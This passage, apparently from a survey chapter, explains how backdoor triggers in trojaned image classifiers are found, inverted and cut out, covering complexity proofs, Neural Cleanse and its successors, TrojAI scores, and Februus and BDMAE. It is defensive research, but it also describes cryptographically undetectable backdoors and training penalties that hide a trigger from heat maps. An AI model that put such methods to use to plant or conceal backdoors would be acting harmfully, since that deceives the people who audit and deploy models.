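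Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, accept this ambiguity and count a search as successful if it finds any trigger whose attack success rate reaches a chosen threshold. They also found that a search can need fewer queries if it records which label the model returns, and not just whether it is the target. In a set of 48 possible trojaned models, each with a single working trigger, finding the trigger took 5 queries in the worst case with full labels and 47 with only hits and misses. In a second set, with the same success rates and the same overall frequency of each label, it took 15 queries with full labels, because the wrong labels were less informative in combination.

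### Counting the candidate regions

The first and last column and the first and last row determine a rectangle. In a 32 by 32 image, there are 32 × 33 / 2 = 528 ways to choose the columns and the same number of ways to choose the rows, so the image contains 528² = 278,784 rectangles. A 224 by 224 image contains 25,200² = 635,040,000.

The removal test takes one classification per rectangle, and the transfer test, which pastes the rectangle onto 100 clean images, takes 100. At 10,000 classifications a second, running both tests on every rectangle takes about 47 minutes for the small image and 74 days for the large one. Running the transfer test only on rectangles that pass the removal test reduces this. For the large image, the removal tests take about 18 hours, and the remaining transfer tests add to that.

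If the patch can have any shape, the large image, with its 50,176 pixels, has 2^50,176 candidate regions, a number with 15,105 digits.

### Deciding whether a network has a trigger

Without a stamped image, the investigator has to search for the contents of the patch as well. In September 2026, Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, worked out how hard this search is in the worst case. The problem starts with a network N, a region I, a finite set G of allowed pixel values, a set A of permitted inputs and a target class j. The question is whether there exists a patch τ such that, for all permitted inputs x, the network outputs the target class once τ overwrites the region:

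∃ τ ∈ G^I ∀ x ∈ A: N(x with I overwritten by τ) = j

Wurm proved that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning among the hardest in the class Σ₂ᵖ, for networks of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Σ₂ᵖ is part of the polynomial hierarchy, which sorts problems into levels of difficulty. The first level contains NP, where a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP, where a "no" does. Checking robustness, meaning whether a network's answer survives every small change to a picture, is in coNP, since a single change that alters the answer proves the network isn't robust. Σ₂ᵖ is one level higher. Even after someone proposes a patch, checking that it works on all inputs is a coNP problem.

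The proof starts from a logic puzzle known to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The puzzle has two groups of true-or-false variables, u and v, and a list of m conditions, each an "or" of up to three variables or their negations. The task is to decide whether there is a setting of u for which no setting of v satisfies all m conditions. Wurm turns the puzzle into a network with one input per variable. The network's first output counts the satisfied conditions, and its second output, the target class, is always m − ½. The patch covers the u inputs and may contain only zeros and ones. The second output is larger exactly when at least one condition fails, so a patch is a trigger exactly when it solves the puzzle.

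With the two conditions "u or v" and "u or not v", the second output is 1.5. If the patch sets u to 1, both conditions hold and the count is 2, so the network outputs the first class. If it sets u to 0, only one condition can hold, so the count is at most 1 and the network outputs the target class whatever v is. The trigger is therefore u = 0. Fractional values of v don't change this, because the count for a fractional input never exceeds the count for the same input rounded to zeros and ones.

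Robustness checking involves only a "for all", while finding a trigger puts a "there exists" in front of it. Running a robustness checker on every possible 8 by 8 patch of black and white pixels would take 2^64 runs. Wurm shows that no method can get every case right with only polynomially many calls to such a checker, unless the higher levels of the polynomial hierarchy turn out to be no harder than the lower ones, which few complexity theorists expect.

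The problem differs from an investigator's because it fixes the region in advance and requires the trigger to work on every permitted input. In the proof, that means every possible input, including pure static. The yellow square would not meet this requirement because it worked on only 90.3% of stamped stop signs.

It is not known whether the problem is equally hard when the patch can contain any real number. The proof fails in that case because an input of ½ makes both "u" and "not u" count as false, so a patch can work without solving the puzzle. Wurm suggests that this could be why gradient-based searches, which adjust pixels continuously, find triggers that nobody planted. The explanation looks weak for ordinary image files, because in his counterexample a pixel stored at level 127 out of 255 is close enough to ½ to have the same effect.

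### What a stamped image changes

A stamped image makes the problem easier if the trigger is an opaque rectangle. This follows from the definitions above but is not one of Wurm's theorems. Once the investigator picks a rectangle, they can copy its contents from the stamped image. Instead of searching over all possible patches, they only need to check 278,784 rectangles, each for whether its patch works on all inputs. One failing input per rectangle proves that none of them works, so the problem drops to coNP, the same class as robustness checking.

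This depends on the rectangular shape. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies ReLU networks whose inputs are zeros and ones. It calls a set of input values a sufficient reason if those values force the network's answer whatever the other values are. An opaque trigger that works on every input is a sufficient reason for the stamped image's label. The paper proves that checking whether a given set is a sufficient reason is coNP-complete, but that deciding whether one with at most k values exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. So if the patch can have any shape, the worst case is as hard with a stamped image as without one. The limit k is necessary because the whole image, which corresponds to the full mask, is always a sufficient reason for its own label.

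In practice, a trigger only needs to work on most images, which an investigator can check by sampling. Hwang and Seok use a standard bound. If an investigator measures the success rates of L candidates on r random images each, the chance that any measured rate is off by more than η is at most 2L·e^(−2rη²). For 278,784 rectangles, 1,000 images and a margin of 10 percentage points, that chance is about 0.1%. This takes 279 million classifications, or less than eight hours at 10,000 a second. For a small image with an opaque rectangular patch, then, the investigator's difficulty is choosing among the many rectangles that pass, rather than having enough computing power to test them.

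### Backdoors designed to be undetectable

A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem can still have many easy cases, but cryptographers have also proved results about backdoors that an attacker deliberately builds to be hard to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives two main constructions, both based on standard cryptographic assumptions.

The first uses digital signatures. An attacker with a secret key can slightly alter any input so that the model gives the answer they want. Without the key, no efficient algorithm that can only query the model will find any input on which the backdoored model differs from the honest version. In the second, the attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with its random numbers. No efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor, even given the weights and training data.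 Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for a method called random Fourier features and gave a similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), later researchers extended such results to pretrained image networks and, for some deep networks, to investigators with unlimited computing power.

In these backdoors, the attacker uses the key to compute a separate change for each input, so there is no patch to cut out and paste. In the signature version, even someone who has seen altered inputs can't make a new one, so the transfer test would fail on a genuine backdoored input.

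*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that data poisoning can't achieve this kind of secrecy. If the model learns the attacker's secret rule only from the labels of poisoned examples, an investigator with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and obtain an equally accurate rule. Kaneko experimented on language models, but the proof applies to image classifiers too. This approach is little help to someone with a single stamped image, and the rule it produces recognizes stamped images without isolating the trigger's pixels.

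### Triggers and natural features

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) raise an objection that more computing power would not answer. They trojaned a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by pasting hats onto training pictures of cats without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the model towards "cat". They also found that adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make a model answer "tennis ball" even when nobody has tampered with its training data. A photograph that originally contained such a ball could therefore pass the removal test, the transfer test and the noise control with no attacker involved.

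Khaddaj and colleagues argue from examples that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. They study how to find poisoned pictures in a training set, but the same difficulty arises with a single stamped image. Their examples don't establish how common it is for natural features to act like triggers. The other results don't settle what happens in typical cases either, since Wurm's hard networks encode logic puzzles and the undetectable backdoors require an attacker who sets out to build one. An ordinary poisoned classifier whose trigger is a yellow square may be much easier to investigate.

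Every defence therefore has to rely on some assumption. *Neural Cleanse* assumes that the trigger is small, and an attacker can get around that by using a large one, such as the hat. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, meaning that adding one more training example with the trigger changes the model's output on pictures that contain it more than the same addition would for any other feature. They argue that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason to single out the attacker's. Measuring strength this way requires retraining the model on many different subsets of the training data, which an investigator with only a model and a stamped image can't do.

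## Inverting a trigger from the model alone

An investigator who has the model but no stamped image has to construct a suspect patch. Trigger inversion does this by optimisation, starting with an arbitrary patch and adjusting its pixels until the model classifies clean pictures stamped with it as the target class. Most inversion methods are based on Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019.

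### Neural Cleanse step by step

A single patch that makes a clean traffic-sign classifier label every picture "speed limit" will probably have to be large, because it must outweigh everything else in the picture. In a trojaned classifier, the yellow square is enough. The smallest patch that works for the attacker's target class is therefore no larger than the trigger, and Wang and colleagues expect it to be much smaller than the patch any other class would need. Neural Cleanse finds a small working patch for every class and checks whether one of them is unusually small.

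For one candidate class y, the search goes like this:

1. Choose a starting mask m and pattern t, which can be random numbers.
2. Stamp them on a batch of clean images x with the patch formula, and run the results through the model M.
3. Calculate the loss, L(M((1 − m)·x + m·t), y) + λ·Σm. The first term is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. It is 0.01 if that probability is 99% and 4.6 if it is 1%. The second term is the sum of the mask values, multiplied by a penalty weight λ.
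4. Use the gradient to change every mask and pattern value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then return to step 2.
5. Adjust λ along the way. As Cheng and colleagues describe it, λ starts small, so that the search can find a pattern that works, and then rises, which shrinks the mask.

A large λ at the start would favour the empty mask, which makes the second term zero, while a λ that stayed small would let the search keep unnecessary pixels. Wang and colleagues adjust λ so that the model still classifies more than 99% of the clean images as y with the trigger applied.

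The investigator repeats the search for every class and compares the L1 norms of the resulting masks. Suppose a model with ten classes gives norms of 15, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80 and 85. The median is 71, and the median distance from it is 7. Multiplying this distance by 1.4826 gives 10.4, which is comparable to a standard deviation. The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median divided by this scaled value, so the class with a norm of 15 scores 56/10.4 = 5.4. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median. Medians work well here because one or two extreme values barely change them.

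Wang and colleagues tested six trojaned models that recognised handwritten digits, traffic signs or faces. They had trojaned four themselves, using a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The other two were face recognition models from an earlier attack, whose designers had shaped the trigger to excite particular neurons. All six models scored above 3, while their clean counterparts all scored below 2, and the method flagged the true target class in all six.

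It also wrongly flagged 23 classes in a model that recognised 1,283 people, mostly because of the threshold. If the norms follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of them, or 29 of the 1,283, would lie more than two standard deviations below the middle by chance.

Searching every class is slow. For the 1,283-person model, the search took 14.6 seconds per class on one graphics card, or 5.2 hours altogether. The ranking of the classes settles early, so Wang and colleagues stopped after about ten rounds of optimisation and finished the search only for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones, which took 1.3 hours. K-Arm (2021) works on one class at a time, chosen partly at random but with a preference for classes whose trigger is already small or is shrinking fast. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), this reduces scanning time by 62–99%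 compared with methods that search every class.

The outlier test fails when the attacker's trigger is about as large as the patch needed to send every picture to an honest class. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, the test no longer detected white squares larger than 14 by 14. In the 1,283-person model, it still detected triggers that covered 39% of the picture. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes, because the patch for an honest class has to be larger when there are more classes.

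Finding a trigger that works on only one victim class requires a separate search for each pair of victim and target classes, or 1,806 searches for the 43 traffic signs.

### Smaller than the stamped patch

The inverted triggers worked slightly better than the real ones. Every one that Wang and colleagues recovered had an ASR above 97.5%, compared with 97.0% for the attackers' originals. But none had the same size as the original:

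| Model | L1 norm of the true mask | L1 norm of the inverted mask | Inverted as a share of true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, white square | 16 | 12.0 | 75% |
| Traffic signs, white square | 16 | 14.7 | 92% |
| 1,283 faces, white square | 25 | 22.8 | 91% |
| 65 faces, white square | 576 | 171.1 | 30% |
| Neuron-based attack, square | 3,481 | 311.2 | 9% |
| Neuron-based attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | 16% |

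The loss explains part of the gap. Pixels that don't lower the cross-entropy still add to the penalty, so the search removes them. Wang and colleagues add that a model may not learn the trigger's exact shape and colour during training, so the pattern it responds to most strongly can differ from the one the attacker stamped. When they inverted white square triggers on colour images, many of the recovered pixels weren't white.

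For the four white squares, the inverted trigger at least appeared in the right corner, but for the two neuron-based attacks it appeared elsewhere in the picture and looked different. Wang and colleagues think that retraining a network to respond to a few chosen neurons also affects other neurons, so a wider range of patterns can set off the backdoor. Their search then returns the smallest of these patterns.

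The difference between the inverted trigger and the true one can matter when repairing a model. In one of these models, Wang and colleagues removed the 30% of neurons in one late layer that reacted most strongly to the inverted trigger. The inverted trigger's ASR fell to 10.1%, but the true trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. Retraining the model for one pass on correctly labelled images stamped with the inverted trigger worked better, bringing the true trigger's ASR down to 3.7%. An inverted trigger can therefore help repair a model even when it looks little like the true trigger.

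One class can also have several triggers. When Wang and colleagues trained a traffic-sign model to respond to any of nine white squares, each in a different position, a single search found only one of them. They had to invert and retrain three times to bring every square's ASR below 5%.

### The trouble with multiplying mask and pattern

The patch formula makes the search awkward because it multiplies the mask m by the pattern t. The stamped pixel is x + m·(t − x), so the effect of a small change in the pattern is proportional to m, and where the mask is close to 0 the gradient contains almost no information about the right colour. The effect of a small change in the mask is proportional to t − x, so the gradient contains almost no information about the mask where the pattern matches the photograph. In a pixel that belongs to the trigger, a wrong colour can keep the mask near 0, which in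 turn can keep the colour from being corrected.

The penalty also favours faint masks with extreme colours. To brighten a grey pixel from 0.30 to 0.37, the search can combine a mask of 0.5 with a pattern value of 0.44, or a mask of 0.1 with pure white. The second option incurs a fifth of the penalty. Because the penalty adds up the mask values, a hundred pixels with a mask of 0.05 incur the same penalty as five pixels that the trigger replaces completely.

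Tao, Shen and colleagues, in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), observed this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. Over ten runs of Neural Cleanse, a large share of the mask values ended up between 0 and 0.1. One inverted trigger changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels but sent only 66% of airplane images to "dog". The faint changes contributed to the trigger's effect. When the researchers removed them, starting with the faintest, the ASR dropped quickly once about 150 pixels were left.

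Their alternative has no mask. Each colour value gets two adjustable numbers, p for brightening and n for darkening:

x' = clip(x + 255·½(tanh(p) + 1) − 255·½(tanh(n) + 1))

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, and "clip" limits values to the range from 0 to 255. A p of −3 brightens the pixel by 0.6 levels, a p of 0 by 127.5 and a p of 3 by 254. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so the search tends to settle on either no change or the largest possible change, although it can still move away from either one later. With a single tanh running from full darkening to full brightening, "no change" would lie on the steepest part of the curve, where the search would rarely stay. The size penalty uses the same curve, stretched by a factor of ten, and counts only the most changed of a pixel's three colour channels.

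Tao and colleagues found a 39-pixel pattern that made a classifier label 83% of airplanes as "dog". On an ImageNet classifier with 224 by 224 pixel images, their pattern changed 822 pixels and made the model label 70% of loggerhead turtles as "kangaroo". The Neural Cleanse pattern changed about 27,000 pixels and succeeded on 28%. Their method took four minutes, compared with nine for Neural Cleanse. Most of the Neural Cleanse triggers stopped working when the researchers rotated the image by two degrees.

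These comparisons used clean classifiers, so there was no stamped patch to recover. The experiments measure how well the search finds small patterns that exploit the classifiers' natural weaknesses. The gain was smaller on trojaned models. Using the new search in K-Arm raised its accuracy on the models of a detection competition by two percentage points, from nearly 90%.

The new search also detected four models trojaned with WaNet, the warping attack. It gave them anomaly indices between 2.25 and 3.15, while Neural Cleanse gave them 1.03 to 1.74 and missed all four. A small set of brightened and darkened pixels can't reproduce a warp, but Tao and colleagues think the models had learned simple features of the warp, such as curly lines. The investigator would learn that the model is trojaned and which class is the target, but would get a misleading picture of the trigger.

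### Restricting the search to plausible triggers

Even a better optimiser can miss the trigger. Cheng and colleagues point out that stamped pictures may occupy a small, isolated region of all the inputs that a model assigns to the target class, while ordinary pictures of that class occupy a large one. Gradients calculated on clean pictures tend to lead towards the large region, so the search returns something like the natural features of the target class. Later methods try to prevent this by building in assumptions about what a trigger is like.

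TABOR (2019) keeps the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse and adds more penalties. Some discourage triggers that are too large or scattered. Others require the pattern to produce the target class by itself, and the picture to return to its true class when the masked region is blanked out, much as in the removal test. TopoTrigger penalises the number of separate pieces in a trigger. It also runs several times and rewards each new candidate for differing from the earlier ones, which Reese and colleagues say raises the chance that one of them is the real trigger.

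Such assumptions help when they are true. Cheng and colleagues describe a scanner customised for a competition whose organisers had announced that the triggers would be single-colour polygons. The scanner's designers therefore required all pixels in the inverted trigger to have the same colour, but an investigator facing an unknown attacker would not have this information.

A more general assumption is that a trigger corresponds to a flat region in the space of possible pictures. A picture with only three pixels is a point in three-dimensional space, with the pixels' brightnesses as its coordinates. An opaque trigger that sets the third pixel to 0.8 moves every such picture onto the plane where the third coordinate is 0.8. If the trigger always works, the model assigns the whole plane to the target class. *Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2022) proves that a trigger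 with a 100% success rate, in a model with no other triggers, corresponds to exactly one such flat region. The paper writes the region as Ax = At, where A is a diagonal matrix with the mask on its diagonal, and calls it a hyperplane, although a patch of several pixels fixes several coordinates. The equation holds for masks of zeros and ones, but not for translucent triggers, because the pixels they stamp still differ from picture to picture.

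FeatureRE (2022) applies the idea to the network's internal features, the numbers that its middle layers calculate from a picture. Triggers that warp or recolour a picture don't fix any pixel values, but they may push some of the features to fixed values. FeatureRE therefore looks for a change that, applied to any picture, pushes a subset of the features onto a common hyperplane and makes the model output the target class. Reese and colleagues give its accuracy at detecting trojaned models as 93% across attacks including the yellow-square kind and WaNet. UNICORN (2023) goes further and searches for the space in which the attacker built the trigger.

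BTI-DBF (2024) also works with features but begins with the harmless ones. It finds a set of features sufficient for the model to classify clean images correctly and treats the rest as those a backdoor could use. It then trains a second network to alter images so that the first set stays the same and the rest change as much as possible. This avoids a separate search for every possible target class.

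SmoothInv (2023) needs only one clean image. A search on a single image normally produces only the faint speckle of an adversarial example. To avoid this, SmoothInv adds random noise to the image, removes it with a diffusion model (a network that generates images by removing noise step by step), and classifies the result. It repeats this many times and averages the classifications. Faint speckles no longer affect the average, so the search has to make a visible change to reach the target class. In a trojaned model, the easiest visible change is often something like the trigger.

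DISTIL (2025) needs no clean images or training data. A diffusion model generates candidate triggers from noise, and at each step the suspect classifier's gradients steer the generation towards the target class. The search therefore covers only patterns that the diffusion model can generate, which is meant to exclude patterns that fool the classifier but are unrelated to the backdoor. A trigger of random pixels would be hard for it to find, since a diffusion model trained on ordinary pictures seldom generates one.

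CLIP, which matches images with text, has no fixed list of classes to check, so the investigator needs another way to find the backdoor's target. InverTune (2025) runs adversarial attacks on the model and looks for a text label that the altered images match unusually often. It then searches for a trigger that reproduces the backdoor's effect on the model's internal features.

### Inverted triggers beside the true ones

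Few experiments measure how closely an inverted trigger resembles the true one. Cheng and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 by stamping clean pictures with the true trigger and with the one Neural Cleanse found, then comparing the results. They did the same for BEAGLE, their own method, which also uses ten stamped images. The table covers the yellow-square attack (BadNets), a watermark from the neuron-based attack (TrojNN) and an attack that varies the patch from picture to picture (Dynamic). The last column compares pictures carrying the true trigger to the same pictures without it.

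| Attack | ASR, both methods | SSIM, Neural Cleanse | SSIM, BEAGLE | PSNR, Neural Cleanse | PSNR, BEAGLE | PSNR, no trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 100% | 0.78 | 0.96 | 17.8 | 28.9 | 22.8 |
| TrojNN | 100% | 0.58 | 0.98 | 15.9 | 30.6 | 19.4 |
| Dynamic | 100% | 0.73 | 0.81 | 18.2 | 20.2 | 25.6 |

All the inverted triggers worked every time, but those from Neural Cleanse resembled the original triggers much less than BEAGLE's did. Measured by PSNR, an image with no trigger was closer to the image stamped with the original trigger than an image with Neural Cleanse's trigger was, in all three attacks. For BEAGLE, this happened only on Dynamic.

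Cheng and colleagues offer the comparison only as a reference, since Neural Cleanse had no stamped images to work from. The scores cover the whole picture, so they don't distinguish a patch in the wrong place from one with the wrong colours, or from faint marks elsewhere. But they do show that a high ASR isn't evidence that the investigator has recovered the attacker's trigger. The search minimises a loss that rewards a high ASR, so a high ASR shows only that the search met its own objective. To check for recovery, the investigator needs information that the search didn't use, such as a picture that the attacker stamped.

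### Results from the TrojAI programme

The largest test of trigger inversion was TrojAI, a research programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. In each detection round, research teams received trained models, typically half of them trojaned, and had to estimate the probability that each one was. Reese and colleagues list the results of three teams that used inversion: Purdue University with the University of Massachusetts, the research institute SRI International, and Indiana University. The scores are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. For image classifiers they were:

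| Round | Purdue–Massachusetts | SRI | Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |

The programme also scored the estimates by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. Answering 50% for every model scores 0.69, and the target for the early rounds was below 0.348. The Purdue–Massachusetts team met this target in all four of its rounds. Indiana's detector scored 6.19 in August 2020, which means it was often certain and wrong.

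Inversion gave acceptable results in more than half of all the rounds, which also included language models and game-playing agents. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger. The main alternative, a statistical analysis of the weights, is much faster but doesn't produce a trigger for an investigator to examine.

In some respects, the scores make inversion look better than it is. Cheng and colleagues note that the organisers disclosed details of the attacks before each round, including the kinds of trigger and their range of sizes. SRI's TopoTrigger also fed its candidate triggers into a separate classifier trained on models known to be clean or trojaned, and its accuracy rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of those models. Neither AUC nor cross-entropy measures whether the inverted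 trigger looked like the injected one.

Results are worse without tuning. Cheng and colleagues ran the original Neural Cleanse on sets of 20 trojaned and 20 clean models, where guessing would score 50%. It classified 88% of the models correctly when the trigger was a patch that worked on every class, but only 53% when the patch worked on a single victim class and 45% when the trigger was a colour filter called Toaster.

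On the models from the second round, Neural Cleanse caught 85 of the 92 trojaned with the kind of patch it was designed to find, but it also flagged 85 of 552 clean models. Reese and colleagues blame many such false alarms on natural triggers, like the tennis ball that worked on a clean model.

Ex-Ray (2021) tries to recognise natural triggers from the neurons involved. In its example, two people differ only in their noses. Swapping the activations of the "nose" neurons between their photographs swaps the model's predictions, so these neurons represent the natural difference between the two classes. Ex-Ray finds the smallest such set of neurons for a pair of classes, then finds the set that represents the difference between pictures with and without the inverted trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, it dismisses the trigger as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural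 Cleanse by 25%.

Object detectors, which locate and label several things in one picture, posed a related problem. Some attackers train a model to ignore patches that resemble the trigger, so that only the precise pattern works. This makes the search for the trigger harder, even though it leaves fewer wrong patterns to find. Reese and colleagues report that in many such cases ODSCAN, an inversion method for object detectors, could find only triggers with an ASR of 50–70%. Patches that exploit natural weaknesses in clean models can also exceed 50%, so ODSCAN couldn't distinguish them from triggers by ASR alone and also had to use the model's confidence in each detected object.

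Reese and colleagues name several limits of inversion in general. It assumes that the trigger is consistent across images and small, at least in its effect on the network's features. It takes a lot of computing power and careful tuning. Scanners such as Neural Cleanse needed an average of 50 hours per object detector in a round that allowed ten minutes. Inversion works poorly when several triggers lead to the same target class, and it can fail when the attacker makes the trigger indistinguishable from patterns in ordinary data.

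## Finding and filling the region in one stamped image

A stamped image already contains the trigger, so an investigator needs to find the patch, cut it out and fill the hole, rather than construct a trigger. The two main ways to find the patch are attribution and intervention. Attribution traces the model's answer back to the pixels that contributed most to it, which usually requires the model's weights. Intervention hides parts of the picture and checks whether the answer changes, which requires only the model's output.

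### Reading the patch off a heat map

The usual attribution method in this field is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017. It relies on the last convolutional layer of the classifier, which produces a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each map has high values where one learned feature occurs in the picture. One map might respond to white lettering, for instance, and another to yellow squares. Grad-CAM turns the stack into a single heat map:

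1. Take the model's raw score for the class it predicted, and calculate how much the score would rise if each cell of each feature map rose slightly.
2. Average these gradients over each map, which gives one weight per map.
3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together and replace negative totals with zero.
4. Rescale the result to run from 0 to 1 and enlarge it to the size of the picture.

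Suppose that on the stamped stop sign, the lettering map is 4 in the centre and 0 in the corner, while the yellow map is 0 in the centre and 5 in the corner. If their weights for "speed limit" are −0.2 and 0.6, the weighted total is −0.8 in the centre, which becomes zero, and 3 in the corner, so the corner with the patch is the hottest part of the picture.

The heat map is coarse, so the edge of the hot region will rarely follow the edge of the patch. In ResNet-50, a common classifier, an image of 224 by 224 pixels is reduced to a 7 by 7 grid by the last convolutional layer, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels.

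SentiNet, the detector with the noise control, uses Grad-CAM to find suspicious regions, then pastes them on other pictures. *MISA* (2021) similarly extracts high-attribution pixels and pastes them on clean images. Pasting would miss input-aware triggers, because each works on only one image. A heat map may still find them, since Dunnett and colleagues class them as local marks, like the yellow square.

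### Cutting out the hot region

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) uses the heat map to repair the picture. It replaces every part of the picture where the heat exceeds a threshold with a grey box, fills the box with plausible content and passes the result to the classifier. The fill matters because grey boxes alone lower the classifier's accuracy by up to 10%.

The threshold depends on the task. Doan and colleagues lowered it, removing more of the picture, as long as accuracy on held-out pictures stayed within 2% of its original level. The resulting thresholds were 0.7 for CIFAR-10 and faces, 0.8 for German traffic signs and 0.5 for Belgian ones.

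Februus fills the region with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has a generator, which draws the missing content, and a discriminator, which learns to tell drawn pictures from real ones. Februus uses two discriminators, one for the whole picture and one for the filled region. Doan and colleagues trained the GAN on clean, unlabelled pictures with grey boxes of random sizes in random places. The generator's loss combines the discriminators' outputs with the squared difference between the fill and the real pixels under the box.

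They tested Februus on classifiers that they had trojaned themselves, with triggers such as a flower, a Post-it note, a flag on a shirt and a facial tattoo:

| Task | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy on restored stamped images | Accuracy of a clean model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.25% | 90.08% | 90.34% |
| German traffic signs | 100% | 0.00% | 96.64% | 96.60% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 100% | 0.12% | 96.98% | 96.63% |
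| Faces | 100% | 0.00% | 91.78% | 91.84% |

The whole process took at most 30 milliseconds per picture, while SentiNet needed 23.3 seconds for the same task.

With larger patches, Februus still removed enough of the patch to disable the trigger, but accuracy fell once the patch covered more than 14% of the picture, because the GAN had too little of the sign left to work from. When the Post-it note covered 25% of a German traffic sign picture, the ASR after Februus was only 1.93%, but accuracy was down to 80.61%. About one picture in six therefore got a label that was neither the true one nor the attacker's.

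### When the heat map covers the object

Februus cuts the hottest region out of every picture without first deciding whether the picture is stamped. In a clean picture of a stop sign, that region is likely to be part of the sign. This did little harm in Doan and colleagues' own tests, where accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.65 percentage points for German signs, 1.44 for Belgian signs and less than one for the other two tasks.

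The results were worse on other networks. In *Mask and Restore*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023) reran Februus with two newer variants of Grad-CAM, because the original worked poorly on deeper networks, and used the best of three thresholds for each attack. With one variant, XGradCAM, the shallow network that Doan and colleagues had used classified 90.0% of the restored CIFAR-10 images correctly, but the deeper VGG16 classified only 45.7% correctly. On a ResNet-50 that recognised faces, accuracy on clean faces fell from 95.5% to 65.5%. The heat map's quality depends on the network and the layer it is read from, and an investigator with a single stamped image has no easy way to check it.

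Triggers that work only on certain victim classes are also difficult. Doan and colleagues trained a face recognition model in which the trigger worked on 50 people out of 170. Februus reduced the ASR from 97.95% to 15.24%, and the model labelled 83.61% of the restored pictures correctly. Such a model has to recognise the person as well as the patch, so the heatmap probably highlights part of the face too. Removing a larger region would have lowered the ASR further but also reduced accuracy.

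An attacker who controls the training can try to keep the patch from standing out on the heatmap. Doan and colleagues simulated this by adding a penalty to the training loss for heat on stamped pictures. A weak penalty made no difference to Februus. A strong one lowered both the attack's success rate and the model's accuracy. It also cut the model's average confidence to below 20%, which would give an investigator reason to be suspicious.

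### Hiding random squares

Intervention repeats the removal test on different parts of the picture instead of using a heat map. The investigator has to choose what to hide each time.

Sun and colleagues' own method, BDMAE, hides most of the picture at once. It uses a masked autoencoder, a network trained to redraw photographs from a small visible part. The autoencoder divides a picture into a grid of 14 by 14 squares, or 196 altogether. BDMAE then works as follows:

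1. Hide 147 squares at random, which is 75% of the picture, let the autoencoder redraw them, and record the classifier's label. Do this 25 times, in five batches of five.
2. Give each square a label score, which is the share of the 25 trials in which the square was hidden and the label changed.
3. Give each square an image score. For each batch, assemble a picture entirely from redrawn squares and compare it with the stamped image using SSIM. The score is 1 minus the SSIM, averaged over the batches. It tends to be high at the patch, because the autoencoder has no reason to draw a yellow square that it can't see.
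4. Refine each score ten times. Take the highest-scoring squares and hide half of them, favouring squares that touch each other. If the label changes, raise the scores of the hidden half by 0.05 and lower those of the other half by the same amount. If it doesn't, do the reverse.
5. Average the two scores and redraw the squares above a threshold. BDMAE does this for five thresholds, from 0.6 down to 0.4, and blends the results. If more than 25% of the squares would pass the lowest threshold, it raises all five.

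The refinement is necessary because the first scores barely separate the trigger from its surroundings. Suppose the trigger fits inside one square and the label changes whenever that square is hidden. The square is hidden in 75% of trials, so its label score is about 0.75. But every other square is also hidden in about three-quarters of those trials, so it scores about 0.56. With 25 trials, each score has a random error of nearly 0.1, and a few of the 195 other squares will probably match the trigger square's score by chance.

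A larger trigger weakens the label score. If the trigger spans four squares and still works when any one of them is visible, the label changes only when all four are hidden, which happens in about 31% of trials. The image score is weak for small triggers, because a one-pixel patch hardly affects the SSIM. In tests on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues found that the image score alone performed poorly on a one-pixel trigger and that the label score alone got worse as the trigger grew. Combining the two scores worked for all the sizes they tried.

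BDMAE needs nothing from the classifier except its predicted label. It also needs no clean pictures, because the autoencoder comes already trained on ImageNet. With the larger of two autoencoders, the results for patches and small icons were:

| Dataset | Clean pictures, before | Clean pictures, after | Stamped pictures, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 92.7% | 91.1% |
| German traffic signs | 98.5% | 98.4% | 96.0% |
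| ImageNet, 10 classes | 89.5% | 83.9% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 84.0% | 72.6% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 82.3% | 69.5% | 73.9% |

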